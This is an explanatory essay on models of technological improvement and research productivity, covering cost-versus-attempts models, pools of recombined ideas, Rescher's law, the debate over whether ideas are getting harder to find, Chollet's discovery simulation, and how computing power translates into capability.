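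Many real technologies show a similar pattern. According to McNerney and colleagues, cost typically falls to about 80% of its previous level each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to a γd of about 3. That figure could come from parts that interact in threes or from isolated parts that are very hard to improve, and nobody can tell which without a good way to measure γ separately. Cumulative production is also just a stand-in for the number of attempts, which nobody records.

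If knowledge W is measured by the total number of attempts, performance in the model is proportional to W to the power 1/(γd). A γd of 2 gives the square-root link, and at any value above 1, Kurzweil's feedback is too weak to produce exponential growth. Performance can still grow exponentially if the total number of attempts does, but at a slower rate than attempts. For example, if total attempts double every ten years and γd is 3, cost halves every 30 years.

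### Bottlenecks

In real designs, some components are connected to more parts than others. A component can improve when engineers redesign it or another component that affects it. Each redesign changes a group of parts together, and a component's long-run progress depends on the smallest such group that includes it. The component for which this smallest group is largest sets the exponent for the whole technology.

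An imaginary power tool has a motor, a battery, a gearbox and a frame. A change to the motor affects all four parts, but each of the others can be changed alone. The d in the formula is therefore 4, even though three of the four parts improve quickly. As those three get cheaper, the motor makes up a growing share of the total cost, much like the unimproved stage in Amdahl's law.

An extra connection can even speed up improvement. If a change to the battery also affects the motor, the motor can improve in a group of two, and the effective d falls from 4 to 2. This may be partly an artefact of the model, in which any change to a component's surroundings gives it another chance of being cheaper. But it does mean that counting a technology's connections isn't enough to predict how fast it improves.

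Bottlenecks also affect how smooth progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components, 50,000 times each. When four components shared the slowest rate, cost fell fairly steadily because their separate drops averaged out. When one component was slower than all the others, cost stayed flat for long stretches and occasionally dropped by a large amount. A technology can therefore improve smoothly despite severe bottlenecks, provided that there are several of about equal severity.

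In this model, each redesign makes no use of what engineers have learned, and the connections between parts never change. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better, and that engineers often improve a technology by changing how its parts connect. Reducing d would speed up all later progress, so a model with a fixed d could be too pessimistic over long periods.

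### Exponential growth from a pool of ideas

McNerney's model relates cost to attempts but doesn't specify how quickly attempts accumulate. To explain why performance so often grows exponentially over time, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) added an account of where the attempts come from.

They start with a pool of "operating ideas", which include working principles, design tricks and trade secrets. One operating idea is that a glass fibre can carry light from one end to the other, which follows from the scientific fact that light can reflect completely inside a dense material. Engineers in different fields can use this idea. Inventors produce new ideas by combining old ones, often by analogy. The Wright brothers, for example, drew on bicycles, birds and windmills to work out how to control an aeroplane. Economists have also built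 growth models on this kind of recombination.

In each time step, every idea in the pool takes part in one pairing on average, so there are half as many pairings as ideas. Each pairing yields a new idea with probability P. The pool W therefore grows as

W(t + 1) = W(t) × (1 + P/2)

The pool grows exponentially at a rate of ln(1 + P/2) per step. For P = 0.25, the rate is about 0.118, which means the pool grows by 12.5% per step. Basnet and Magee treat a step as a year in their later simulations.

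The remaining steps relate ideas to performance. Basnet and Magee treat each idea in the pool as one attempt to improve the technology. Using McNerney's model with γ = 1, they conclude that the number of ideas a technology absorbs grows as W to the power 1/d. They then assume that engineers change some design parameter, such as the width of a chip's features, in proportion to the number of absorbed ideas.

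How much this helps depends on physics. A blast furnace's output depends on its volume, but its cost depends mainly on its surface area, so output per unit of cost rises in proportion to its width. If performance is proportional to width raised to a scaling exponent A, then A is 1 for the furnace. For combustion engines, A is about 1 or slightly less. Chips benefit much more, because smaller features let more transistors fit into the same area and switch faster. Basnet and Magee estimate that calculations per second per unit of volume rise as features get narrower, with an exponent of 3 or perhaps 4. At an exponent of 3, features that are 10% narrower raise performance by 37%.

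Putting the steps together gives

V ∝ W^(A/d)

growth rate of V = (A/d) × ln(1 + P/2)

The result depends as much on the assumption that the design parameter changes in proportion to absorbed ideas as it does on A or d. If the parameter changed with the square root of absorbed ideas instead, every growth rate would be half as high. Basnet and Magee assume proportionality for simplicity and offer no evidence for it.

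### Two invented technologies

A chip-like sensor might have an A of 3 and a d of 1.5, and a ship's engine might have an A of 1 and a d of 4. Both draw on the same pool of ideas, with P = 0.25.

| | Sensor | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| A/d | 2 | 0.25 |
| Growth rate of performance | 23.6% a year | 2.9% a year |
| Doubling time | 2.9 years | 24 years |
| Pool of ideas after 30 years | 34 times larger | 34 times larger |
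| Performance after 30 years | about 1,170 times higher | 2.4 times higher |

The sensor improves eight times as fast. Physical scaling accounts for a factor of 3, and weaker interactions account for the remaining factor of about 2.7.

Both technologies improve exponentially because the pool of ideas grows exponentially. Performance follows a power law in the number of ideas, so each new idea raises it by a smaller percentage than the last. When the pool holds 100 ideas, one more raises the sensor's performance by about 2%. When it holds 1,000, one more raises it by 0.2%. The model therefore produces exponential curves, but it doesn't support the claim meant to explain them, that each innovation multiplies performance by the same factor.

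The pool's growth depends in turn on growing inventive effort. Basnet and Magee call their assumption that effort grows critical, because growth would stall if the number of attempts didn't rise with the number of ideas. Suppose the pool starts with 10 ideas and inventors make five attempts a year. If attempts keep pace with the pool, it reaches about 340 ideas after 30 years, with inventors making about 170 attempts a year. If attempts stay at five a year, the pool grows only linearly, to about 48 ideas, and the engine's performance grows roughly as the fourth root of time. To support their assumption, Basnet and Magee cite the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates.

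In this model, performance does not affect the pool's growth. If Kurzweil's feedback were added, the sensor's exponent of 2 would lead to a singularity.

### Observed rates in 28 domains

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) examined 28 technological domains and found that an exponential trend over time fitted all of them well, with improvement rates from about 3% to 65% a year. The table gives some of these rates, taken from *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020), and the doubling times they imply.

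| Domain | Measure of performance | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 9.5% | 7.3 years |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| Optical data transmission | data rate times distance, per dollar | 65.1% | 1.1 years |

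These rates are slopes on a natural logarithmic scale, so a rate of 65.1% means growth of about 92% over a year. The invented technologies' rates are on the same scale. Both fall roughly within the observed range, and the engine's rate is near the bottom of it.

Basnet and Magee think that d could plausibly lie between 1 and about 6. If A ranges from 1 to 4, the fastest technology could then improve 24 times as fast as the slowest, compared with 21 times in the data. This is weak support for the model, because nobody has measured d and A across these domains. The highest possible rate would also be only 47% with P = 0.25. Increasing P to about 0.35 raises that rate to 65%, but P is just as uncertain as d and A.

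Chips improve about 6.4 times as fast as engines. Basnet and Magee attribute a factor of 3 or 4 to physical scaling, which leaves a factor of about 2 for interactions. However, their exponent of 3 applies to calculations per unit of volume, while the measured rate applies to transistors per chip. Halving the width of the features on a chip of fixed size quadruples the number of transistors, which is an exponent of 2. Interactions would then have to account for a factor of about 3.

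Some of the spread may also come from the choice of measures. The measure for 3D printing multiplies printing speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. The rates of improvement of these five factors add together, so if each improved by only 7.5% a year, the combined measure would grow by about 37.6%, the recorded rate. A measure with fewer factors would show slower progress for the same machines.

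The data are also thin for some domains. Triulzi and Magee list only five data points for 3D printing and six for MRI scanners. They chose domains partly because long performance records were available, which may favour technologies that kept improving. The 28 domains probably don't cover the full range of improvement rates either. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) found in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* that corn yields improved by only 1.2% to 2.4% a year. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patents to estimate rates of 1.9% to 228.8% a year across 1,757 domains, with software mostly at the top. If those estimates are right, the fastest technology improves about 120 times as fast as the slowest, five times the spread that Basnet and Magee's ranges for d and A allow.

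Evidence on effort fits a shared pool of ideas better than a separate pool for each technology. Magee and colleagues found that performance grew exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not. Basnet and Magee also cite Benson and Magee, who found no correlation between a domain's number of patents and its rate of improvement. But the model goes further than this evidence by treating every idea in the pool as an attempt in every domain. In the model, engineers working on electric motors make as many attempts as chip designers.

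### When combinations run out

The simplest version of the model lets inventors reuse ideas without limit. They could combine a with b, combine the result with a again, then with b, and count each step as a new idea. Basnet and Magee considered this unrealistic, so they also ran a version in which a combination can use each basic idea only once. The total number of ideas is then at most 2ⁿ − 1 for n basic ideas, which is 31 for 5 basic ideas, 1,023 for 10, and about a million for 20. The total grows exponentially at first, then slows and stops at this limit, following an S-curve.

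Science can raise the ceiling by supplying new basic ideas, such as the use of a newly discovered natural effect. In the simulations, a new idea of this kind arrives each time scientific understanding grows by a factor of R. Understanding in turn depends on the pool, because scientists need instruments. The table shows the pool's average growth rate per step.

| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 (frequent new ideas) | R = 3 | R = 5 (rare new ideas) |
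|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 |

When the pool started with only five basic ideas and new ones were rare, it repeatedly reached its ceiling and stopped growing until science supplied more basic ideas. Otherwise it grew at close to 0.118, its rate without a ceiling. Basnet and Magee compare these two patterns to the halting progress of earlier centuries and the sustained progress that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century.

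The lower rows may be too optimistic about the long run. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the ceiling, so a pool can keep growing by 12.5% a step only if one arrives about every six steps. If they arrive less often, the pool must eventually catch up with the ceiling, and a larger initial stock of basic ideas only postpones this. The simulation with ten basic ideas and an R of 5 stalled after a long period of smooth growth. A long exponential record is therefore poor evidence of how close a field is to its limits.

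### Testing the effect of interactions

Interactions may slow some technologies more than others for physical reasons. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, argued that high-power machines are hard to divide into independent parts. To transfer power efficiently, designers must match the electrical or mechanical properties of neighbouring parts, which ties the designs of those parts together. High power also creates side effects such as heat. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can deliberately mismatch the parts to keep them nearly independent.

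Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction on 27 domains. In about 100 of the most-cited patents from each domain, they counted six words or word stems that often indicate trouble between parts, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". For example, the inventor of a capacitor might write that a seal must prevent liquid from leaking onto other components. They chose the words after reading 60 patents closely, and rejected "problem" because inventors often used it for things other than interactions.

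The model predicts that the rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d, so if the word count is proportional to d, domains with fewer of these words should improve faster. Basnet and Magee found a correlation of 0.56 between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count, with a p-value of 0.002. In 20 random selections of 14 domains, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. These selections overlap heavily, so they are not 20 independent tests, but they do show that the result does not depend on any single domain.

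A correlation of 0.56 means that the word counts account for about 31% of the variation in rates. MRI and CT scanners fit the prediction well, since their patents contain few of the words and they improve quickly. Superconductors also have one of the lowest counts, but improve by only 9.5% a year. In an earlier study, *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) predicted the rates better without measuring interactions. They found a correlation of 0.76 between a domain's rate and the number of citations its patents receive in their first three years. But early citations may simply be a result of fast progress, whereas interactions could help to affect how fast a technology improves.

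The largest uncertainty is whether the words measure interactions or something that accompanies them. Information technologies tend to have loosely connected parts, but many also gain a lot from miniaturisation. Basnet and Magee didn't measure the scaling exponent A, so their correlation could partly reflect physical scaling. A more direct test would use design structure matrices, grids in which engineers record which parts affect which others. Basnet and Magee considered this, but could find only one published matrix for a domain whose rate of improvement they knew.

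## How fast useful discoveries arrive

The growth models covered so far mostly assume a supply of discoveries without explaining it. In Moravec's baseline case, people add knowledge at a steady rate, and in the simplest version of Basnet and Magee's idea pool, a fixed share of inventors' attempts succeed. In both, a late discovery takes as much effort as an early one. If the effort per discovery rises fast enough, performance stops growing exponentially even when every discovery multiplies it by the same factor.

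### Rescher's law

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that first-rate findings grow with the logarithm of total investment. Under Rescher's law, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years yields as many first-rate findings as going from one million to two million.

According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher started from the observations that resources for science had grown exponentially while first-rate discoveries had arrived at a roughly constant rate. Rescher chose a logarithmic law to reconcile the two, so the constant rate isn't independent evidence for the law.

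The law is easy to explain if discoveries differ enormously in difficulty and researchers make the easy ones first. Suppose the easiest finding in a field takes one year of work and each later finding takes twice as long as the one before. The first ten take 1,023 years in total and the first eleven take 2,047, so each doubling of total effort yields about one more finding.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, using the number of first-rate contributors as a measure of returns. The logarithm fitted except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root law did better. Under a square-root law, a hundredfold increase in effort still yields ten times as much, which is far more than under a logarithmic one. The returns also fluctuated a great deal. In mathematics,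 the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms grew in proportion to effort or faster, so the law seems to hold only for the best work.

Technology can improve exponentially even if Rescher's law holds. Suppose every doubling of total investment yields ten innovations, and each multiplies performance by 1.2. Performance then rises 6.2-fold with every doubling. If total investment doubles every 15 years, performance grows exponentially, at about 13% a year.

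Cotton-Barratt uses this reasoning to explain Moore's law. He suggests that the same process also explains why the number of drugs approved in America each year has stayed roughly constant, although the resources for finding new drugs have grown exponentially. On his account, discoveries may arrive in much the same way in both industries, but the results differ because chip innovations multiply one another's effects, whereas each approval adds one drug to the list.

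Exponential improvement requires both the rising effort and the multiplication. If the field in the example spent the same amount every year, total investment would take longer and longer to double, and the percentage growth rate of performance would fall towards zero.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Many economic models are more optimistic than Rescher's law. They assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage rate of growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption on several technologies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so the assumption implies that research productivity stays constant.

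The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The paper takes the growth in transistors per chip as a steady 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 41 semiconductor firms and equipment makers and dividing the total by the wages of highly skilled workers. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

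The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the fall was only 8-fold. It was 347-fold when they counted only Intel's research, but that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth, because the company accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, they measured growth by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while TFP growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

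The definition of research productivity already contains a multiplicative link. Research productivity would be constant if a fixed number of researchers produced ideas at a steady rate and each idea raised performance by the same percentage, which is Moravec's baseline. The industry actually needed 18 times as many researchers. We can't tell from this figure which assumption failed, because later researchers could have made fewer innovations each, or smaller ones.

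Exponential growth in effort has still been enough for exponential growth in performance. If effort also grew by 6.8% a year before 1971, the industry's cumulative effort doubled about every ten years, and transistors per chip rose about 35-fold with each doubling. Transistors per chip therefore grew roughly as the fifth power of cumulative effort, which is a very high return. But if firms had then held their research spending constant and this relation had continued, the doubling time for transistors per chip would have lengthened from two years to four within about 15 years and kept lengthening.

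### What counts as one idea?

The same data show research productivity rising enormously when it is measured differently. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out that some improvements to a chip might be proportional and others additive. A design that needs 10% fewer components per transistor lets engineers fit 11% more transistors on any chip. A thinner material might allow a fixed number of extra transistors.

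If every idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research output should be measured by how many transistors engineers add per year. That number was more than a million times higher in 2014 than in 1971. Divided by the 18-fold rise in researchers, it gives a 64,197-fold increase in research productivity, whereas measuring output by percentage growth gives an 18-fold fall. As with Kurzweil's and Moravec's links, we can't tell from the growth curve alone which is right.

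Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They called their measure "just a convenient definition" and wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add over 30 million times as much density as the first, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more researchers.

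Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition changes from case to case. For medicine, Bloom's group measured ideas by the years of life they saved, an additive measure, because life expectancy tends to rise linearly. Crop yields rose linearly too, but the group used percentages for them.

They reject the 41-fold figure for the whole economy because TFP is a poor measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. This is a serious problem because the figure was meant to answer another doubt about the case studies, that every field may slow down but be replaced by new ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Only a measure that covers the whole economy could rule that out, and TFP seems too crude to do so.

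In a reply that Guzey's group published with the essay, Bloom and his co-authors asked whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally good researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. They added that linear growth in other fields strengthens their case, because research effort in those fields grew exponentially.

The two sides mostly agree on the question that matters for Kurzweil's argument, which is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the answer depends only on the number of researchers and the growth rate, not on the form of an idea. They also find it very unlikely that the number of researchers needed for Moore's law stayed constant. Their objection undermines the claim that ideas have become scarcer, but a constant research effort still looks insufficient for exponential growth.

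Finding out which link is weakening requires a count of ideas that doesn't depend on growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used patents as that count and followed American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the relation between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in labour productivity stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined.

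This suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas slowed the firms down. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas have become harder to sell. But patents vary in how much knowledge they represent, and labour productivity depends on much besides technical performance, so the result is weak evidence about chips. It also doesn't show that each patent multiplies productivity. A steady relation between two percentage growth rates fits a power law better, like the one in Basnet and Magee's model.

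### A field with 100 discoveries

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet built a small simulation of how progress in a field slows. He thought scientific progress had been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources. In his view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years, although the number of scientists was rising about tenfold every half century.

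In the simulation, a new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time. Each has 100 points of effort and spends them on the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

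An exponential decline has a constant ratio between successive terms, so this decline is not exponential, although Chollet calls it that. The second contribution is 0.39 times the first, and the third is 0.79 times the second. If the ratio had stayed at 0.39, all the researchers who ever entered the field could have contributed at most about 1,307 points in total, which is less than the 1,357 that the first three contributed.

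One can work out the true pattern from the setup. Researchers do best by taking the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort. Suppose they have taken every discovery with a ratio of impact to effort above some threshold r. On average, as long as r is at least 1,

total impact so far = 3,333/r

total effort so far = 1,667/r²

Lowering the threshold by half doubles the total impact but quadruples the total effort. Eliminating r gives

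total impact ≈ 82 × √(total effort)

The table compares this with two alternatives. Under the logarithmic law, the contributions fall roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

| Researcher | Simulation | Square-root law | Logarithmic law | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 801 | 816 | 801 | 801 |
| 2nd | 310 | 338 | 401 | 310 |
| 3rd | 246 | 260 | 267 | 120 |
| 10th | not reported | 132 | 80 | 0.2 |

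The square-root law comes within 10% of all three simulated values. It treats discoveries as divisible, which probably explains why its estimates are slightly too high.

The square root appears because the amounts of effort that discoveries require are spread evenly. If successive discoveries take 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on units of effort, the first n take about n²/2 units in total, so the number of discoveries grows with the square root of effort. Rescher's law came from amounts that double, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Chollet likewise says that each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next, but he simulated something close to the evenly spread case.

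This changes his conclusion. Suppose total effort grows tenfold every 50 years, in line with his figure for scientists. By the square-root law, total impact then grows about 3.2-fold every 50 years, so progress is still exponential, at half the growth rate of effort. Progress would be linear only if total impact grew with the logarithm of effort. If each additional researcher's impact were smaller than the previous one's by a constant factor, total impact would have a ceiling, and adding researchers would only bring the field to it sooner.

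The exponential phase ends when the threshold r falls to 1 and the square-root formula stops holding. By then, about 17 researchers have collected two-thirds of the total impact. With effort growing tenfold every 50 years, this phase would last about 60 years from the first researcher. After that the returns fall faster, and all 100 discoveries take only about 50 researchers' worth of effort.

The size of the pool determines how long growth stays exponential, as well as the scale of the graph. Chollet says that it changes only the scale. With a million possible discoveries whose costs can take any value from 0 to 100, the square-root phase would last until about 167,000 researchers had worked in the field, which would take about 260 years if effort kept growing at the same rate.

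He also anticipates the objection that new paradigms add discoveries to the pool. He replies that paradigm shifts come from a finite pool of their own, which runs down in the same way, so the supply of discoveries grows only linearly. But if returns to the search for paradigms also follow the square-root law, exponentially growing effort expands the supply of discoveries exponentially for as long as plenty of possible paradigms remain.

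Nobody knows how impact and effort are distributed in a real field. Chollet chose uniform distributions because he had no data, and told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog. Still, Wagner-Döbler's data also fit a square root in young disciplines, and a logarithm later. A field might show both patterns if its discoveries required different amounts of effort. Researchers would make the many easy ones first, and after that each discovery would take far more effort than the last.

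### The self-improving AI that runs out of discoveries

Chollet then applied the exponential decline to an AI system that studies AI and rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes the system faster at finding the next one, but has less impact than the last by a constant factor. The system's total knowledge and speed therefore approach ceilings, and its rate of progress falls towards zero.

Under the square-root law, the system would take longer to stagnate. If its research speed is proportional to its total knowledge, the model matches the earlier case of a square-root link with full feedback, so knowledge grows linearly until the pool runs low. If returns were better than a square root, growth would accelerate. The forecast of stagnation therefore depends heavily on the exponential decline, which the simulation doesn't support.

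The research that AI systems produced in 2026 shows no sign of stagnation, at least in mathematics. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, while drug discovery and experimental biology have not accelerated nearly as much. The mathematical results are some evidence against the view that early researchers take nearly everything of value, since mathematics is thousands of years old and AI still found important results.

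They are not a direct test of the forecast, though, because a proof doesn't usually make the system that found it better at research. Chollet also allowed for rapid early progress if there were many big discoveries to make, and for continued linear progress if the system received exponentially growing computing resources, which AI developers have been providing.

### More combinations than anyone can test

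A deeper objection to a finite pool of discoveries is that each discovery provides material for others. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. If even a small fixed share of the pairs yields new ideas that can be paired in turn, the number of possibilities eventually grows faster than any exponential.

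Researchers have to test pairs of ideas to find out which ones work. Suppose 1% of pairs yield something useful and researchers can test 1,000 pairs a year. They find about ten new ideas a year, whether there are 5,000 untested pairs or five billion. For discoveries to grow by 5% a year, the number of tests has to grow by 5% a year too. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn the abundance of potential ideas into usable ones.

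This addresses the worry that a field will run out of things to try, but the growth rate still depends on research effort. Basnet and Magee avoid this limit in their idea pool by assuming that attempts grow as fast as ideas.

The 1% success rate is also a weak point, because the remaining combinations could get worse as researchers work through the promising ones. According to *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), the economist George Akerlof reportedly raised this objection at an early seminar on the subject, asking whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones, who co-wrote the research productivity paper with Bloom, built a model in which nearly all combinations are useless and each improvement is harder to find than the last.

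### Searching for a better recipe

Jones compares ideas to recipes. Each recipe has a productivity drawn at random from some distribution, and people use only the best one they have found. After people have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/K, whatever the distribution.

The expected number of record-breaking recipes is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which is roughly the logarithm of K. It comes to about 7.5 after a thousand recipes and 14.4 after a million. If every trial takes the same effort and only records count as first-rate findings, searching at random for something better also produces Rescher's law.

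How much each new record improves performance depends on how quickly very good recipes become rare. If recipe quality follows a Pareto distribution, each record beats the previous one by the same percentage on average, so records multiply performance. Extremely good recipes are rarer in an exponential distribution, where each record beats the previous one by the same amount on average, so records add to performance.

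The economist Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that productivity grows exponentially if the number of trials grows exponentially and the distribution is Pareto. With a thin tail, the same growth in trials yields only linear growth in productivity. Jones was uneasy about relying on the Pareto assumption, and asked whether combinations could produce exponential growth without it.

If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2 to the power N recipes. The table shows the expected productivity of the best of these recipes when productivity follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1.

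| Ingredients | Recipes | Expected productivity of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 56.0 |

Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the productivity of the best recipe. So if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too, even though excellent recipes are extremely rare. If recipe productivity follows a distribution with even thinner tails, such as the normal distribution, growth is slower but still exponential.

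The weak point is the number of evaluations, in the middle column. Going from 20 to 40 ingredients takes about a million times as many, and adding a forty-first doubles the number. Jones assumes that researchers learn how good all these recipes are, and that the number of ingredients they cover grows exponentially as the number of researchers does. If each evaluation took a fixed amount of effort, exponentially growing effort would add ingredients only at a constant rate, and productivity would grow linearly. Weitzman's limit on testing would then explain the slow progress Chollet thought he saw.

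The assumption is more reasonable if researchers can dismiss most recipes without trying them. A cook doesn't have to make chicken ice cream to know it's a bad idea, and a chemist who understands why one compound fails can rule out a whole family of similar ones. But each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so researchers would have to get better at ruling them out just as fast, and nothing in the model explains why they would.

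In Kortum's version of the model, each valuable idea is a large proportional improvement, so a constant number per year is enough for steady exponential growth, whereas in the combinatorial version ideas are small and the number per year has to rise exponentially. Jones points out that annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours the combinatorial version. Jones also cites a study of American patents, in which the share based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades.

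Chollet would object that patent counts reflect how many people work in a field and are a poor measure of its progress. This criticism is fair for raw counts but less so for counts of breakthrough patents, though these depend on someone's choice of what qualifies as a breakthrough.

If Jones is right, growth would be exponential because the number of useful ideas grows exponentially, with each idea adding about as much as the last. This would support Kurzweil in an odd way, because his linear link would be about right but his list of innovations that multiply one another's effects would be irrelevant.

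### Hypotheses waiting for a test

AI is changing the balance between proposing ideas and testing them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that saving would let a scientist do about a fifth more work.

But the extra work doesn't necessarily yield a fifth more discoveries. Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. This is close to Weitzman's prediction that potential ideas would accumulate faster than people could process them.

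AI also creates some of the extra testing, because scientists have to check its output. Among those who save time by using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The effort required varies by field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a protein in the laboratory to learn whether it works as predicted. This may partly explain why AI has moved faster in mathematics than in drug discovery.

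These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. A growing backlog could mean that good hypotheses are waiting for laboratory time, or that AI has made it easy to write down poor ones.

Automated laboratories could ease the bottleneck, but for now they are expensive and handle mostly chemistry. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

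AI could speed up discovery without more experiments if it helped scientists choose which ones to run. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and 2% of them yield something useful. An AI system that ranked the candidates well enough to raise the share to 4% would double the laboratory's discoveries, and a larger backlog of candidates would give it more to choose from. The survey doesn't measure whether this is happening, but it did find a shift towards safer questions, which might raise the success rate while producing fewer of the first-rate findings that Rescher's law describes.

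## How computing power translates into capability

In Kurzweil's feedback equation, knowledge grows in proportion to performance, but in 2003 he conceded that exponential gains in processing often bring only linear gains in knowledge, citing chess and speech recognition as examples. If a chess program gains a fixed number of rating points each time its computing power grows tenfold, exponential growth in computing improves it by about the same number of points every year.

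"Knowledge" here means something like skill at a task, which is closer to capability than to W, the know-how for building computers. There are at least two ways to include the concession in the growth equations, and they have very different consequences.

### Two readings of Kurzweil's concession

Kurzweil's concession could mean that the stock of knowledge, W, is the logarithm of performance, V. This is Moravec's multiplicative link, V = exp(W), rearranged, and it doesn't determine how either quantity grows over time. If so, Kurzweil conceded nothing, because he already held that innovations multiply.

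Alternatively, the rate of discovery could be the logarithm of performance:

dW/dt = ln V

If a machine's capability were the logarithm of its performance, V, and it made discoveries in proportion to its capability, knowledge, W, would grow in proportion to ln V. If performance is also exponential in knowledge, then ln V = W and dW/dt = W. Knowledge would then grow exponentially and performance double-exponentially.

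Because logarithmic feedback keeps performance finite at every date, Kurzweil could have combined it with a multiplicative link to derive his double exponential. He would not have needed the growing resources or the network formula that he used.

With his linear link, however, logarithmic feedback makes growth only slightly faster than linear. Suppose a machine starts with a performance of 2 and makes discoveries at a yearly rate equal to the base-2 logarithm of its performance, which is one a year at first. After three years, its performance is just over a million if each discovery doubles it, but only about 8 if each discovery adds 1.

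### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured how capability had risen with computing power in five fields. They collected records of how well systems performed and how much computing power those systems used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

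| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | successful offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

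Chess shows why equal gains in capability might need exponentially more computing. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, every extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million.

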